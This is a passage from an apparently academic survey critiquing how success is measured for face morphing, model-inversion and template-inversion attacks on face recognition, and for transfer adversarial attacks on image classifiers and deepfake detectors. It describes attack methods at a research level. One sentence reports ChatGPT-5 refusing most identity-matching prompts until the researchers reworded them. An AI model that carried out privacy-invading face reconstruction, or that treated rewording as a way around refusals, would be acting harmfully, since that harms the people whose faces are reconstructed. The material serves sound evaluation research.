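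Later work has mostly reported attack potential across several systems. *StableMorph* (2025) reports it for morphs made with Stable Diffusion, along with measures of image quality. The gap to landmark morphs remained in the 2025 comparison on ElasticFace but may be closing. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports that morphs generated from identity embeddings have an attack potential comparable to that of landmark methods.

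## Reconstructed faces scored by an evaluator trained like the target

The target model can be a valid evaluator of a morph, because the attacker wants that model to accept the image. The choice of evaluator matters more for model inversion, because most tests of it concern privacy, and no recognition model directly measures what a stranger could learn from a reconstructed face.

### From a class label to a face

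Plug & Play Attacks (PPA) is one of the standard methods. In a typical test, the target is a classifier trained on FaceScrub, a collection of 37,878 photographs of 530 celebrities. The classifier assigns every picture to one of those 530 people, even if the picture shows somebody else. The attacker has the classifier but none of the photographs it was trained on, and also has a StyleGAN2 face generator trained on FFHQ, which has no people in common with FaceScrub.

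To reconstruct person $y$, the attacker starts with a sample of latent vectors. The generator turns each vector into a face, and the classifier gives its confidence that the face belongs to $y$. The attacker then uses the gradient of that confidence to change the vector. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) repeats this for 50 steps, then selects the final pictures. The generator and the classifier stay fixed throughout. Each change to the vector may bring the face closer to $y$ or merely exploit some pattern that the classifier associates with $y$.

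A second classifier then scores the result. For FaceScrub, it is usually InceptionV3, trained on the same photographs of the same 530 people as the target. The attack counts as a success if this classifier's top prediction is $y$. Using a second network can reveal errors peculiar to the target, but not errors that both networks learned from their shared data.

### Why a false success is a Type I adversarial example

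In a Type I adversarial example, the model's answer stays the same although the true identity has changed. For a model $f$, an original $x$ and a changed version $x'$,

$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad O(x')\neq O(x),$$

where $O$ is again the ideal judge of identity. Ho and colleagues point out that a false success in model inversion meets the same two conditions, with the target as $f$, a correctly classified photograph of $y$ as $x$ and the reconstruction as $x'$. The methods are alike too. One way to make a Type I example is to fix a classifier and keep changing the input to raise its confidence in a chosen class, which is also how inversion works.

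The definition doesn't mention how the picture was made, so the exact formal match proves less than it might seem to. An ordinary photograph of a stranger also meets both conditions if the classifier mistakes it for $y$. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for an unusually strong tendency to fool a second model as well, which ordinary mistakes should not show.

They collected reconstructions that had failed to capture the person and counted how many the evaluator still accepted. For comparison, they took the same number of real faces from FFHQ and assigned each a random identity from the private dataset.

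| Attack and private data | Evaluator | Failed reconstructions accepted | Unrelated real faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The difference is huge, but this comparison makes a large difference easy to get. With 530 identities, a random label matches the evaluator's prediction about 0.19% of the time, so the last column was bound to be close to zero. The failed reconstructions had also come from an attack that pushed the target towards $y$, while the real faces had not been selected in this way. The experiment shows that the failed reconstructions contain something that makes both networks classify them as $y$, but not whether that something is meaningless to people or a partial likeness, such as the right hair and face shape on the wrong face. Real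 faces of other people that the target misclassifies as $y$ would have been a harder and more informative control.

The distinction hardly affects the score, though, because in both cases the evaluator counts a picture as a recovered identity when it is not one.

### The reassessment of 27 setups

Ho and colleagues then replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the person and asked whether the images showed the same person. They instructed it to allow for aging, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. They ran this test on 27 combinations of attack, dataset and target model, four of which included a defence against inversion.

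When PPA is used against a ResNet18 classifier, the usual evaluator accepts 91.39% of the reconstructed faces, while Gemini accepts 28.37% of the same pictures. If we treat Gemini's answers as correct, the usual evaluator accepts 94.58% of the successful reconstructions and 90.09% of the failed ones.

Out of 1,000 reconstructions, about 284 would then be true and 716 false. InceptionV3 accepts 268 of the true ones and 645 of the false ones, which gives the published rate of about 91%. But only 29.4% of the reconstructions it accepts are true, compared with 28.4% of all 1,000. Its acceptance is therefore almost useless for judging whether a particular reconstruction worked. Its rejection is a little more informative, since about 18% of the rejected reconstructions are true.

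The other rows show that the size of the gap between the two success rates is a poor guide to how well the evaluator works. These are percentages, again with Gemini's answers as the reference:

| Attack, generator's training images, target | Success, usual evaluator | Success, Gemini | True ones accepted by usual evaluator | False ones accepted by usual evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FFHQ, ResNet18 | 91.39 | 28.37 | 94.58 | 90.09 |
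| IF-GMI, MetFaces, ResNet18 | 72.50 | 1.56 | 90.91 | 72.21 |
| PLGMI, CelebA, VGG16 | 98.73 | 73.73 | 98.46 | 99.49 |
| KEDMI, FFHQ, VGG16 | 42.47 | 38.07 | 44.31 | 41.33 |
| PPA, AFHQ, ResNeSt101 (dog breeds) | 81.98 | 74.58 | 89.11 | 61.07 |

In the KEDMI row, out of 1,000 pictures, the usual evaluator wrongly accepts about 256 and wrongly rejects about 212. These errors nearly cancel, so the two success rates differ by only 4.4 points. In the PLGMI row, it accepts false reconstructions slightly more often than true ones. The evaluator does best on dog breeds, perhaps because a breed is a broader category than a person.

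The largest gap comes from a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. InceptionV3 accepts 72.50% of the results and Gemini accepts 1.56%. Style may explain some of this gap, since a model comparing a painted face with photographs could reject the match even when the facial features are correct.

This effect also occurs when the attacker has no access to gradients. Ho and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only the label the target assigns to each picture. The usual evaluator accepted 81.65% of the attack's true reconstructions and 79.01% of its false ones.

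The choice of evaluator can also change which defence looks best. Against an undefended ResNet101, PPA scores 84.69% with the usual evaluator and 28.68% with Gemini. One defence, TL-DMI, trains only the later layers on the private photographs and leaves the earlier layers as they were after training on public images. It lowers the usual score to 34.17%, which looks like a large gain in privacy, but the Gemini score falls only to 25.09%. Another defence, RoLSS, removes some of the connections that let information skip layers. It looks weaker than TL-DMI with the usual evaluator, at 43.47%, but stronger with Gemini, at 19.46%.

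Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI makes the target less like the evaluator, whose layers have all adapted to the private data, so false reconstructions transfer less well. If so, a defence can lower its reported leakage just by making the target's representation less like the evaluator's. This circularity favours the defender, and researchers would get credit for changes that give little protection.

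### How reliable is the replacement?

All these error rates assume that Gemini's judgements are correct. Ho and colleagues first checked the model on real photographs. On FaceScrub it recognised 93.84% of the matching people and wrongly accepted 4.41% of the others. On CelebA the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity. It then did about as well as Gemini on FaceScrub.

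Real photographs are an easier test for Gemini because nobody has optimised them to fool a model. A more relevant test uses 300 reconstructions from ten setups, which four people rated independently. Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three raters agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions the raters had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected, which is about five times its error rate on real FaceScrub photographs.

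Those percentages fit only one split of the 215 pictures, 62 successes and 153 failures. Gemini, the replacement evaluator, would then have accepted 59 of the successes and 35 of the failures. That makes 94 pictures, about 50% more than the people counted as successes. The test also left out the 85 pictures on which the raters were evenly divided, which are probably the hardest to judge.

A second comparison with human judgement gives Gemini a lower false acceptance rate, 15.13%, compared with 43.70% for the usual evaluator. Both figures are consistent with a set of 119 failed reconstructions, so this comparison probably used a different sample. The usual evaluator's 43.70% is much lower than the 70% or more it gets in 16 of the 23 undefended setups when Gemini's judgements are treated as correct. The samples differ, so these rates are not directly comparable, but the human ratings support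 the existence of the problem more firmly than its reported size.

It would be tempting to correct the main results for Gemini's errors. If it accepts 22.88% of failures and 95.16% of successes, the 28.37% for PPA on ResNet18 would correspond to a true rate of only

$$\frac{28.37-22.88}{95.16-22.88}\approx 7.6\%.$$

The corrected success rate would be about 16.5% with a false acceptance rate of 15.13%, and about 26.8% with the error rates from real FaceScrub photographs. However, the error rate clearly varies between setups. Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all pictures in the MetFaces setup, which would be impossible if it wrongly accepted 22.88% of failures everywhere. The correction shows at most that Gemini's success rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

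Gemini's mistakes do not explain the result of the control experiment either. The "failed" reconstructions in that experiment appear to be the ones Gemini rejected, since most of the rates in the extended results repeat those from the reassessment. But Gemini rejected fewer than 5% of the pictures that people had accepted, so probably only a few of the "failed" reconstructions were successes, far too few to account for an acceptance rate of 89%.

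Ho and colleagues also checked whether the results were consistent. Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08% of the ResNet18 reconstructions, close to the 28.37% for Gemini 2.0. Changing the reference photographs had little effect, and rephrasing the question changed the result by about three points. However, two versions of one model family can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the human ratings. Scoring 71,880 reconstructions cost only about $21, which leaves plenty of room in a budget for a larger human sample to calibrate the test.

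### The same pictures, two evaluators

If a shared representation can raise a score, a mismatched one should be able to lower it. Smith and colleagues tested this by giving the same saved reconstructions to two versions of InceptionV3, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to a photograph that confuses the network most, then trains the network on the changed photograph. The network learns to ignore many faint patterns and to rely more on features that survive such changes. Both evaluators were accurate on ordinary FaceScrub photographs, with the standard one right 96.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 93.3%.

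The attack was PPA, and the targets were ResNet-152 classifiers trained in three different ways. The last column gives the average distance, measured with a third network, FaceNet, between the reconstructions and the real photographs. Lower distances mean greater similarity.

| Training of the target | Success, standard evaluator | Success, adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
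| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, smaller changes | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, larger changes | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The ordinary target leaks almost twice as many identities as the target in the last row when measured with the standard evaluator, but about half as many when measured with the other. A difference in strictness alone cannot explain this reversal, because a stricter evaluator would have lowered both scores. Each evaluator gives the higher score to reconstructions from the target whose training resembled its own.

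CelebA shows a weaker reversal. With the standard evaluator, the ordinary target scores 45.9% and the more strongly adversarially trained target scores 26.6%. With the adversarially trained evaluator, they score 51.8% and 73.4%. Here the ordinary target also scores slightly higher with the adversarially trained evaluator, so similarity of training does not explain every difference.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard score underestimates leakage when the target relies on robust, visible features. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish which evaluator is more accurate. The paper treats neither as ground truth and includes no human ratings in the comparison. On FaceScrub, the adversarially trained evaluator used the same training procedure and the same limit on the changes as the target in the last row, so its 90.1% could be inflated for the same reason as the 82.3%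 in the first row.

The FaceNet distances, a rough third measure, are fairly similar for all three targets and well below the 1.088 for TL-DMI in the same experiment. Reconstructions from the target in the last row are slightly further from the real photographs than those from the ordinary target, and reconstructions from the more mildly trained target are slightly closer. These small differences don't fit either of the two-to-one ratios, but they suggest that the standard score of 43.0% made the last target look much more private than it was.

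Ho and colleagues found that the standard evaluator overstates success, and these results agree where the two studies overlap. Both ran PPA on ResNet-152 classifiers with ordinary training on FaceScrub. Replacing the usual evaluator with Gemini lowered the score from 86.84% to 30.26% in the study by Ho and colleagues, and replacing it with an adversarially trained evaluator lowered the score from 82.3% to 46.3% in the other. The classifiers and the selection of identities differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but two very different replacements both cut the score by a wide margin. The understatement appears for a kind of target that Ho and colleagues did not include.

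Smith and colleagues also made the attack stronger, since a weak attack is a separate reason a defence can look better than it is. They recommend scoring reconstructions with more than one kind of feature. If two networks give different scores, the result depends on the evaluator, though similar scores may only mean that both networks miss the same things.

### Faces reconstructed from a stored embedding

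Template inversion starts from a stolen embedding instead of a class label. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this open-set case from the closed-set attacks above. Here the private data are the faces of enrolled users, who don't have to be in the training data, and an operator can add a user without retraining the network.

An ordinary recognition model can serve as the evaluator without any training on the private faces, which makes one part of the evaluation easier. But researchers can still score the reconstructed faces with the network they inverted, which is the most circular choice.

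The score also depends on which photograph the reconstruction is compared with. An embedding is computed from one photograph, with its particular pose and lighting, so the reconstruction may reproduce that photograph without being a good likeness in general. Wang and colleagues therefore report Type I accuracy, for matches with the original photograph, and Type II accuracy, for matches with other photographs of the same person. These terms are unrelated to Type I and Type II adversarial examples.

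DiffMI uses a diffusion model trained without the target network. It prepares 1,000 noise patterns that produce recognisable faces and picks the three whose faces are closest to the stolen embedding. It then adjusts each pattern in turn, for up to 100 steps, to bring its face closer to the embedding. The search stops once the similarity reaches 0.98 or 0.99, about the highest value found between two real photographs of one person. Wang and colleagues chose this limit because further steps barely improved the score on the inverted network and made other networks less likely to accept the picture as a match. The worst-case morphs of Kelly and colleagues also stopped improving on other networks while still improving on the one used to guide them.

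They tested every reconstruction on four networks. Two of these, DCTDP and PartialFace, were designed to resist inversion. The published average includes the inverted network itself, but the separate results make it possible to take that network out. These are Type II accuracies in per cent for LFW, a standard collection of face photographs:

| Inverted network | Accepted by that network | Average of the other three | Published average of all four |
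|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.64 | 93.08 | 94.72 |
| DCTDP | 99.44 | 90.67 | 92.87 |
| PartialFace | 98.84 | 79.61 | 84.42 |
| FaceNet | 98.56 | 66.49 | 74.51 |

In the first column of results, all four networks appear equally easy to invert, but the results from the other networks differ by almost 27 points. Wang and colleagues keep the inverted network in the average because an attacker might also want to enter that system, and because without it each attack would be judged by a different set of three evaluators. Those are fair reasons, and the order of the four networks is the same either way. For a claim about privacy, however, the average of the other three is more relevant.

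Wang and colleagues infer that FaceNet protects its users best. FaceNet accepted 91.03% of the reconstructions made from ArcFace embeddings, so it has no general difficulty with faces inverted from another network. This is evidence against the possibility that FaceNet's reconstructions don't transfer simply because it represents faces differently from the other three networks. However, the lower result for FaceNet may partly reflect a more constrained attack, which could change the noise pattern less when inverting FaceNet (a limit of 25, against 35 for the others).

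A user study with ten participants provides some evidence of real likeness, though only for PartialFace. Participants said that the reconstruction and the target showed the same person in 71.5% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they said so for pairs that did not match. In a second task, which is easier to interpret, participants picked the right person from three candidates, with two photographs of each, about 81% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. The wrong candidates were fairly similar to the target, so these reconstructions evidently carried information that people could use.

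Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, count a reconstruction as successful only if it passes the inverted model, passes a model that played no part in training the attack, and looks like the person to a human observer. Their method generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately before combining them into a face. They compare it with three earlier methods, all built on the StyleGAN3 generator.

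Adv-StyleGAN3's success rate falls quickly as the test becomes more independent. On LFW, with thresholds set to accept 0.1% of pairs of different people, ArcFace matched 99.8% of the faces reconstructed from its own embeddings to the original photographs. It matched 69.8% to other photographs of the same people, and ElasticFace matched only 35.4% to those other photographs.

| Method | ArcFace inverted, scored by ArcFace | ArcFace inverted, scored by ElasticFace | ElasticFace inverted, scored by ElasticFace | ElasticFace inverted, scored by ArcFace |
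|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3 | 69.80% | 35.35% | 41.13% | 45.76% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | 66.02% | 62.75% | 55.00% | 46.96% |
| CLIP-FTI | 62.76% | 39.04% | 61.39% | 68.72% |
| LBFTI | 95.09% | 94.08% | 74.34% | 74.12% |

All four columns use other photographs of the person. Among the three earlier methods, Adv-StyleGAN3 is the best when ArcFace scores inversions of itself and the worst when ElasticFace scores them. Choosing among them by the first column alone would therefore select the method that transfers least.

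As with morphs, the raw drop from one evaluator to the other depends partly on how strict each evaluator is. Faces that Adv-StyleGAN3 inverted from ElasticFace scored better on ArcFace than on ElasticFace. This effect cancels out when the advantage of having inverted the evaluator is averaged over both evaluators. On each evaluator, that advantage is the result for faces inverted from that network minus the result for faces inverted from the other. The average is 14.9 points for Adv-StyleGAN3, 8.2 for CLIP-FTI, 5.7 for MSE-StyleGAN3 and 0.6 for LBFTI. LBFTI's high scores therefore do not depend on using the same network as both target and evaluator. They could still depend on features that ArcFace and ElasticFace share, since both versions here use the same architecture, IResNet100.

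The access that LBFTI assumes is less clear. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit pictures to the target and receive embeddings but has no gradients. Yet one of their training losses compares the original embedding with the one the target extracts from the reconstruction. Training a generator on such a loss normally requires gradients through the target. If Shen and colleagues used those gradients, their results apply to an attacker with more access than the one in their threat model.

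Changing the test photographs can affect the acceptance rate more than changing the evaluating network. On AgeDB, where photographs show the same person at widely different ages, ArcFace accepted 33.0% of the faces that LBFTI had inverted from ArcFace embeddings, and ElasticFace accepted 24.9%. On LFW, both accepted about 94% or more. A reconstruction can match photographs from one period of someone's life without matching those from other periods.

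Shen and colleagues propose two automatic measures of human likeness. Both compare the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth with those in the original photograph, one using pixels and the other using features from VGG-16, an image classifier. LBFTI does better on both than the earlier methods, but it was trained to minimise differences in pixels and VGG-16 features, and it has separate generators for those same parts of the face. Its better scores are therefore partly a result of having been trained to optimise these measures.

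The method's ablation tests show how poorly such a measure can track identity. When Shen and colleagues removed the separate generators for the parts of the face, the VGG-16 measure hardly changed, from 0.2210 to 0.2277 (lower is better), but the share of faces that ArcFace matched to other photographs of the person fell from 95.1% to 13.6%. The reduced version still scored better on the VGG-16 measure than Adv-StyleGAN3 (0.2423), although ArcFace recognised the faces from Adv-StyleGAN3 about five times as often.

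Shen and colleagues also ran a questionnaire, in which 85% of participants judged LBFTI's reconstructions more similar to the originals than those of the other methods. This comparison does not depend on VGG-16 or on either recognition network. But it only ranks the methods, and the most similar of four pictures may still not be similar enough for a stranger to recognise the person.

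## Adversarial examples when attacker and target share training data

The adversarial examples considered here are Type II attacks, which change an image slightly so that the target model gives a wrong answer. An attacker without access to the target can work out the change on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. In tests of these attacks, the surrogate and the target often share training images, as the target and the evaluator do in tests of model inversion. They share them mostly for convenience, since both models are trained on the same public benchmark.

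### How a transfer attack works

The attacker first trains a surrogate $S$ on labelled images. Next, they take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and calculate how each pixel would have to change to increase the surrogate's loss $\mathcal L$, the error that training tries to reduce. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(S(x),y)\big).$$

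Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel value is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The attacker then submits the final image $x'$ to the target $T$ and succeeds if $T(x')\neq y$. A careful test uses only images that $T$ originally classified correctly, because otherwise $T$'s ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

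A rough calculation shows what the last step depends on. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the two models' losses at $x$. For a small $\varepsilon$, FGSM raises the target's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_{T,i}|\;\mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{T,i}).$$

No term is negative if the surrogate is the target, and the terms mostly cancel if the two gradients are unrelated. If all pixels matter equally and the signs agree on 60% of them, the loss rises by 20% as much as it would under a white-box attack, which may be enough to change the target's answer. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if it is a poor copy of the target, and anything that makes the gradients' signs agree more often helps the attacker.

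In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) criticise most earlier tests for giving the attacker the target's exact training images and list of classes while assuming the attacker knew nothing about the model. They think the reverse is more likely, since companies often discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. One of their examples is a hospital that estimates patients' pain from their facial expressions. Someone trying to obtain drugs could train a surrogate model on other photographs, but would not know which images the hospital had used or which kinds of pain its model distinguishes.

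Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they tried to attack the services of large technology companies and did not know what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they point out that benchmarks usually also give the attacker the target's class balance, meaning the share of training images in each class. Defenders often adjust this balance when one class is rare. Many benchmarks also use the same architecture for the surrogate and the target.

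### Why the same change fools two models

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and meaningless to people. They call these non-robust features. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ turn an image into a number. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average,

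$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It might be a faint texture that differs between photographs of cats and dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

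Ilyas and colleagues supported this by training a new network only on images whose labels almost all looked wrong. They had changed each image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so it must have learned something about real cats from the small changes.

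Shared non-robust features explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attacker who disturbs those features in one network also disturbs them in the other. Because these features are common to a kind of data rather than specific to particular photographs, some transfer should occur even between models that have no training images in common.

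This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that exploit quirks of a single classifier. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new network cannot learn anything useful from them. A white-box success rate counts both kinds of example, so an attacker cannot use it to predict how many will work on other networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which builds on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, still describes the field's understanding of transfer as incomplete.

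### Training sets with no images in common

Years earlier, researchers had tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models that share no training images. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made with a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other more often than random noise of similar size did. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained models on separate parts of MNIST and found that adversarial examples transferred between neural networks and between quite different methods, such as decision trees and logistic regression.

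These tests show that transfer doesn't depend entirely on both models having seen the same images. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who has to collect their own data. The same people selected, scaled and labelled the digits in both random halves of MNIST in the same way, so the halves contain nearly the same non-robust features. The tests also compare only training sets that don't overlap, so they don't show how much the attacker gains as the overlap grows.

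### From no overlap to complete overlap

Richards and colleagues varied how much training data the surrogate and target shared. They trained each model on half of the available images, so that the amount of training data stayed constant. At 0% overlap, the models had different halves, and at 100%, they had the same half. They also varied how many classes the two models shared, and gave both the same ResNet architecture. They attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of PGD and measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy, repeating each combination five times on the main datasets.

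The correlations below show how success varied with each kind of overlap. A value of 1 would mean that success rose with overlap along a straight line, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap rose.

| Dataset | Content | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, 10 classes | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.66 | −0.43 |
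| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | larger photographs, 100 classes | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that attacks do not consistently become more successful as the attacker's and target's training data overlap more. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better with no shared images than with complete overlap. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by 35 percentage points when the two datasets shared half their classes and 75% of the images within those classes, a larger drop than in any neighbouring combination.

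The last column is less surprising than their conclusion suggests. On both datasets with 100 classes, success rose clearly with the share of common images. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.82, so a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The main exception is CIFAR-10, where each model learned only five classes. However, these correlations don't measure how many points of success an attacker would lose without the target's images.

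The design also explains some of the irregularity. The percentage of shared images applies only to classes that both models learned. If the models share two of 50 classes, "100% shared images" means only about 4% of their training images are the same. Richards and colleagues measure success only on test images from the shared classes, so with two shared classes, the result depends heavily on which two they are. The results did vary most between runs when the models shared few classes.

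A masked version of PGD keeps the attack from relying on a single wrong class, such as a similar breed of dog, that the target may not have. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, computes the change to the image, and averages over 100 such selections. With masking, the attack's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet hardly depended on the number of shared classes but rose steadily with the proportion of shared training images. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that shared training images inflate an attack's success.

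Richards and colleagues suggest running the masked attack once, with few shared classes and no shared images, to estimate the lowest success rate an attacker can expect. That estimate still assumes that the attacker has the right architecture and images from the same collection, so a real attacker could do worse. Their attack can also change pixel values by up to 0.3. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is about 77 of the 255 brightness levels, several times the limit in the recent tests below. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the damage came from transfer.

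### Images from two search engines

Alecci and colleagues went further by collecting separate datasets. For each of three simple tasks (telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women), they gathered one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They removed duplicates within each set, checked the remaining images by hand and kept 10,000. They then trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 classifiers on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80.

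This gave them 24 models per task. They used each as the surrogate for seven attacks on all 24, including itself, and added six simple distortions that need no surrogate, such as blurring. The total came to 12,960 tests. They sorted the pairs of surrogate and target into eight cases, which they call DUMB after dataset source, model architecture and balance:

| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance |
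|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same |
| C2 | same | same | different |
| C3 | same | different | same |
| C4 | same | different | different |
| C5 | different | same | same |
| C6 | different | same | different |
| C7 | different | different | same |
| C8 | different | different | different |

The success rates for each case are given in charts, with no average loss for each kind of mismatch, but architecture fairly clearly mattered most. The attacks worked much better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures matched, and almost failed in the other four. The strongest attack, TIFGSM, which was designed to transfer, came close to 100% in four of the eight cases when the task was to tell men from women. These appear to be the four with matching architectures. If so, changing the search engine reduced its success very little.

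Shared data may matter more than these results suggest. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, which normally means starting from weights already trained on other images. If all the ResNets started from the same public weights, they shared most of what they had learned as well as a design, regardless of which search engine supplied the fine-tuning images. The Bing and Google sets may also contain some of the same photographs, since both engines search the same web and the check for duplicates covered each set separately.

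The effect of class balance depended on the direction of the attack. A model trained on four dogs for every cat tends to predict "dog". When the target's training data was split 20/80, an attacker could always get it to misclassify images of the rarer class, whatever the surrogate's balance, but found it extremely hard to get it to misclassify images of the more common class. Averaging results over both classes hides this difference, which matters in tasks such as malware detection, where one class is usually rare and the attacker needs to disguise only one of them.

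The evidence on image source is the weakest. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the other direction. For cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates differed ($p=0.01$). But the sources are mismatched in both directions, so this result shows that direction matters but does not measure how much an attacker loses by using a different source from the target.

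The simple distortions are a useful baseline, much like morphs made without a recogniser. Alecci and colleagues compared each distortion with each attack in all eight cases, making 336 comparisons per task. The distortions did better in 79 of these for bikes and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs and 101 for men and women, mostly where the architectures differed. When a black square over part of the picture fools the target as often as a computed change, the attack's success is little evidence of shared features. The computed changes were not always subtle, because the limit on distortion was loose.

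The results of the two experiments are more compatible than they first appear. Richards and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that shared images helped the attacker on the larger datasets. Alecci and colleagues varied both the architecture and the source of the images, and the architecture had the larger effect. A benchmark in which attacker and target share both training data and architecture will therefore usually overstate an outsider's success, but neither experiment provides a correction that can be applied to published success rates. The drop in success without these advantages varied with the dataset, the task and the attack, so researchers have to measure it for the models they are testing.

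### Defences tested under the same conditions

More recently, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, extended the eight cases to adversarially trained targets. They trained 240 targets for each of the three tasks, using ten training methods, and ran 129,600 tests. In 20.53% of their comparisons, the attack did better against the defended model than against the undefended one.

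They single out C4 and C8 as the cases where adversarial training backfired most. Together these account for 60.7% of the failures, but they also contain half of all pairs, because there are more ways to differ in both architecture and balance than to match. Working out how many pairs fall into each case gives a different picture:

| Image source | Architecture | Share of all pairs | Share of failures |
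|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| different | same | 16.7% | 9.6% |
| same | different | 33.3% | 42.8% |
| different | different | 33.3% | 38.5% |

Failures per pair were about twice as frequent when the architectures differed, while the image source made little difference. Researchers who test a defence only with a surrogate of the same architecture are therefore likely to miss many of its failures. A shared architecture can thus make a defence look dependable as well as make an attack look strong. But most of the failures were minor in practice. Nearly three quarters involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before the defence, where a rise of one or two points looks large in relative terms.

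Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied four of the cases to five systems that detect manipulated videos of faces. They allowed changes of up to 9 of the 255 brightness levels and used three attacks, among them FPBA, which alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. These are the success rates in per cent against detectors without a defence:

| Images attacked | Surrogate | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
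|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | the target itself (C1) | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| FaceForensics++ | a different detector (C3) | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Celeb-DF | the target itself ("C5") | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Celeb-DF | a different detector ("C7") | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

On the FaceForensics++ images, the attacker lost between 10 and 26 points by using a different detector as the surrogate. This is a useful measure of the loss from changing the architecture while keeping the training data the same.

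In the two Celeb-DF rows, which Serrano and colleagues call "cross-dataset", only the images under attack came from Celeb-DF. All the surrogates and targets were trained on FaceForensics++, so these rows do not measure the effect of different training data. They therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that an attacker does not need access to the defender's kind of data. Every attack on Celeb-DF did slightly worse when the surrogate was the target itself than when it was a different detector, so something other than access to the target must have limited success on these images. The detectors were also much less accurate on Celeb-DF before any attack.

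Serrano and colleagues then trained the detectors to resist the attacks. Training on examples of all three attacks lowered the average success rate in C1 from 85.7% to 1.1%. When they left one attack out of training and tested with it, it succeeded in 30% to 36% of cases. Most of the difference between 1.1% and these higher rates comes from the defender knowing in advance which attacks the test will use.

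In the most varied version of the defence, the training examples came from all five detectors, and the attack's success rate in C3 fell from 68.7% to 6.2%. The test examples came from the same five types of detector, and apparently from the same networks. Few real defenders would have examples from the attacker's own surrogates to train on. On Celeb-DF images, the success rate with the same defence was about 57%, slightly higher than without it.

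### When the surrogate is adversarially trained

An attacker can also use adversarial training on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested this with networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The surrogates were four small architectures and the targets were eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

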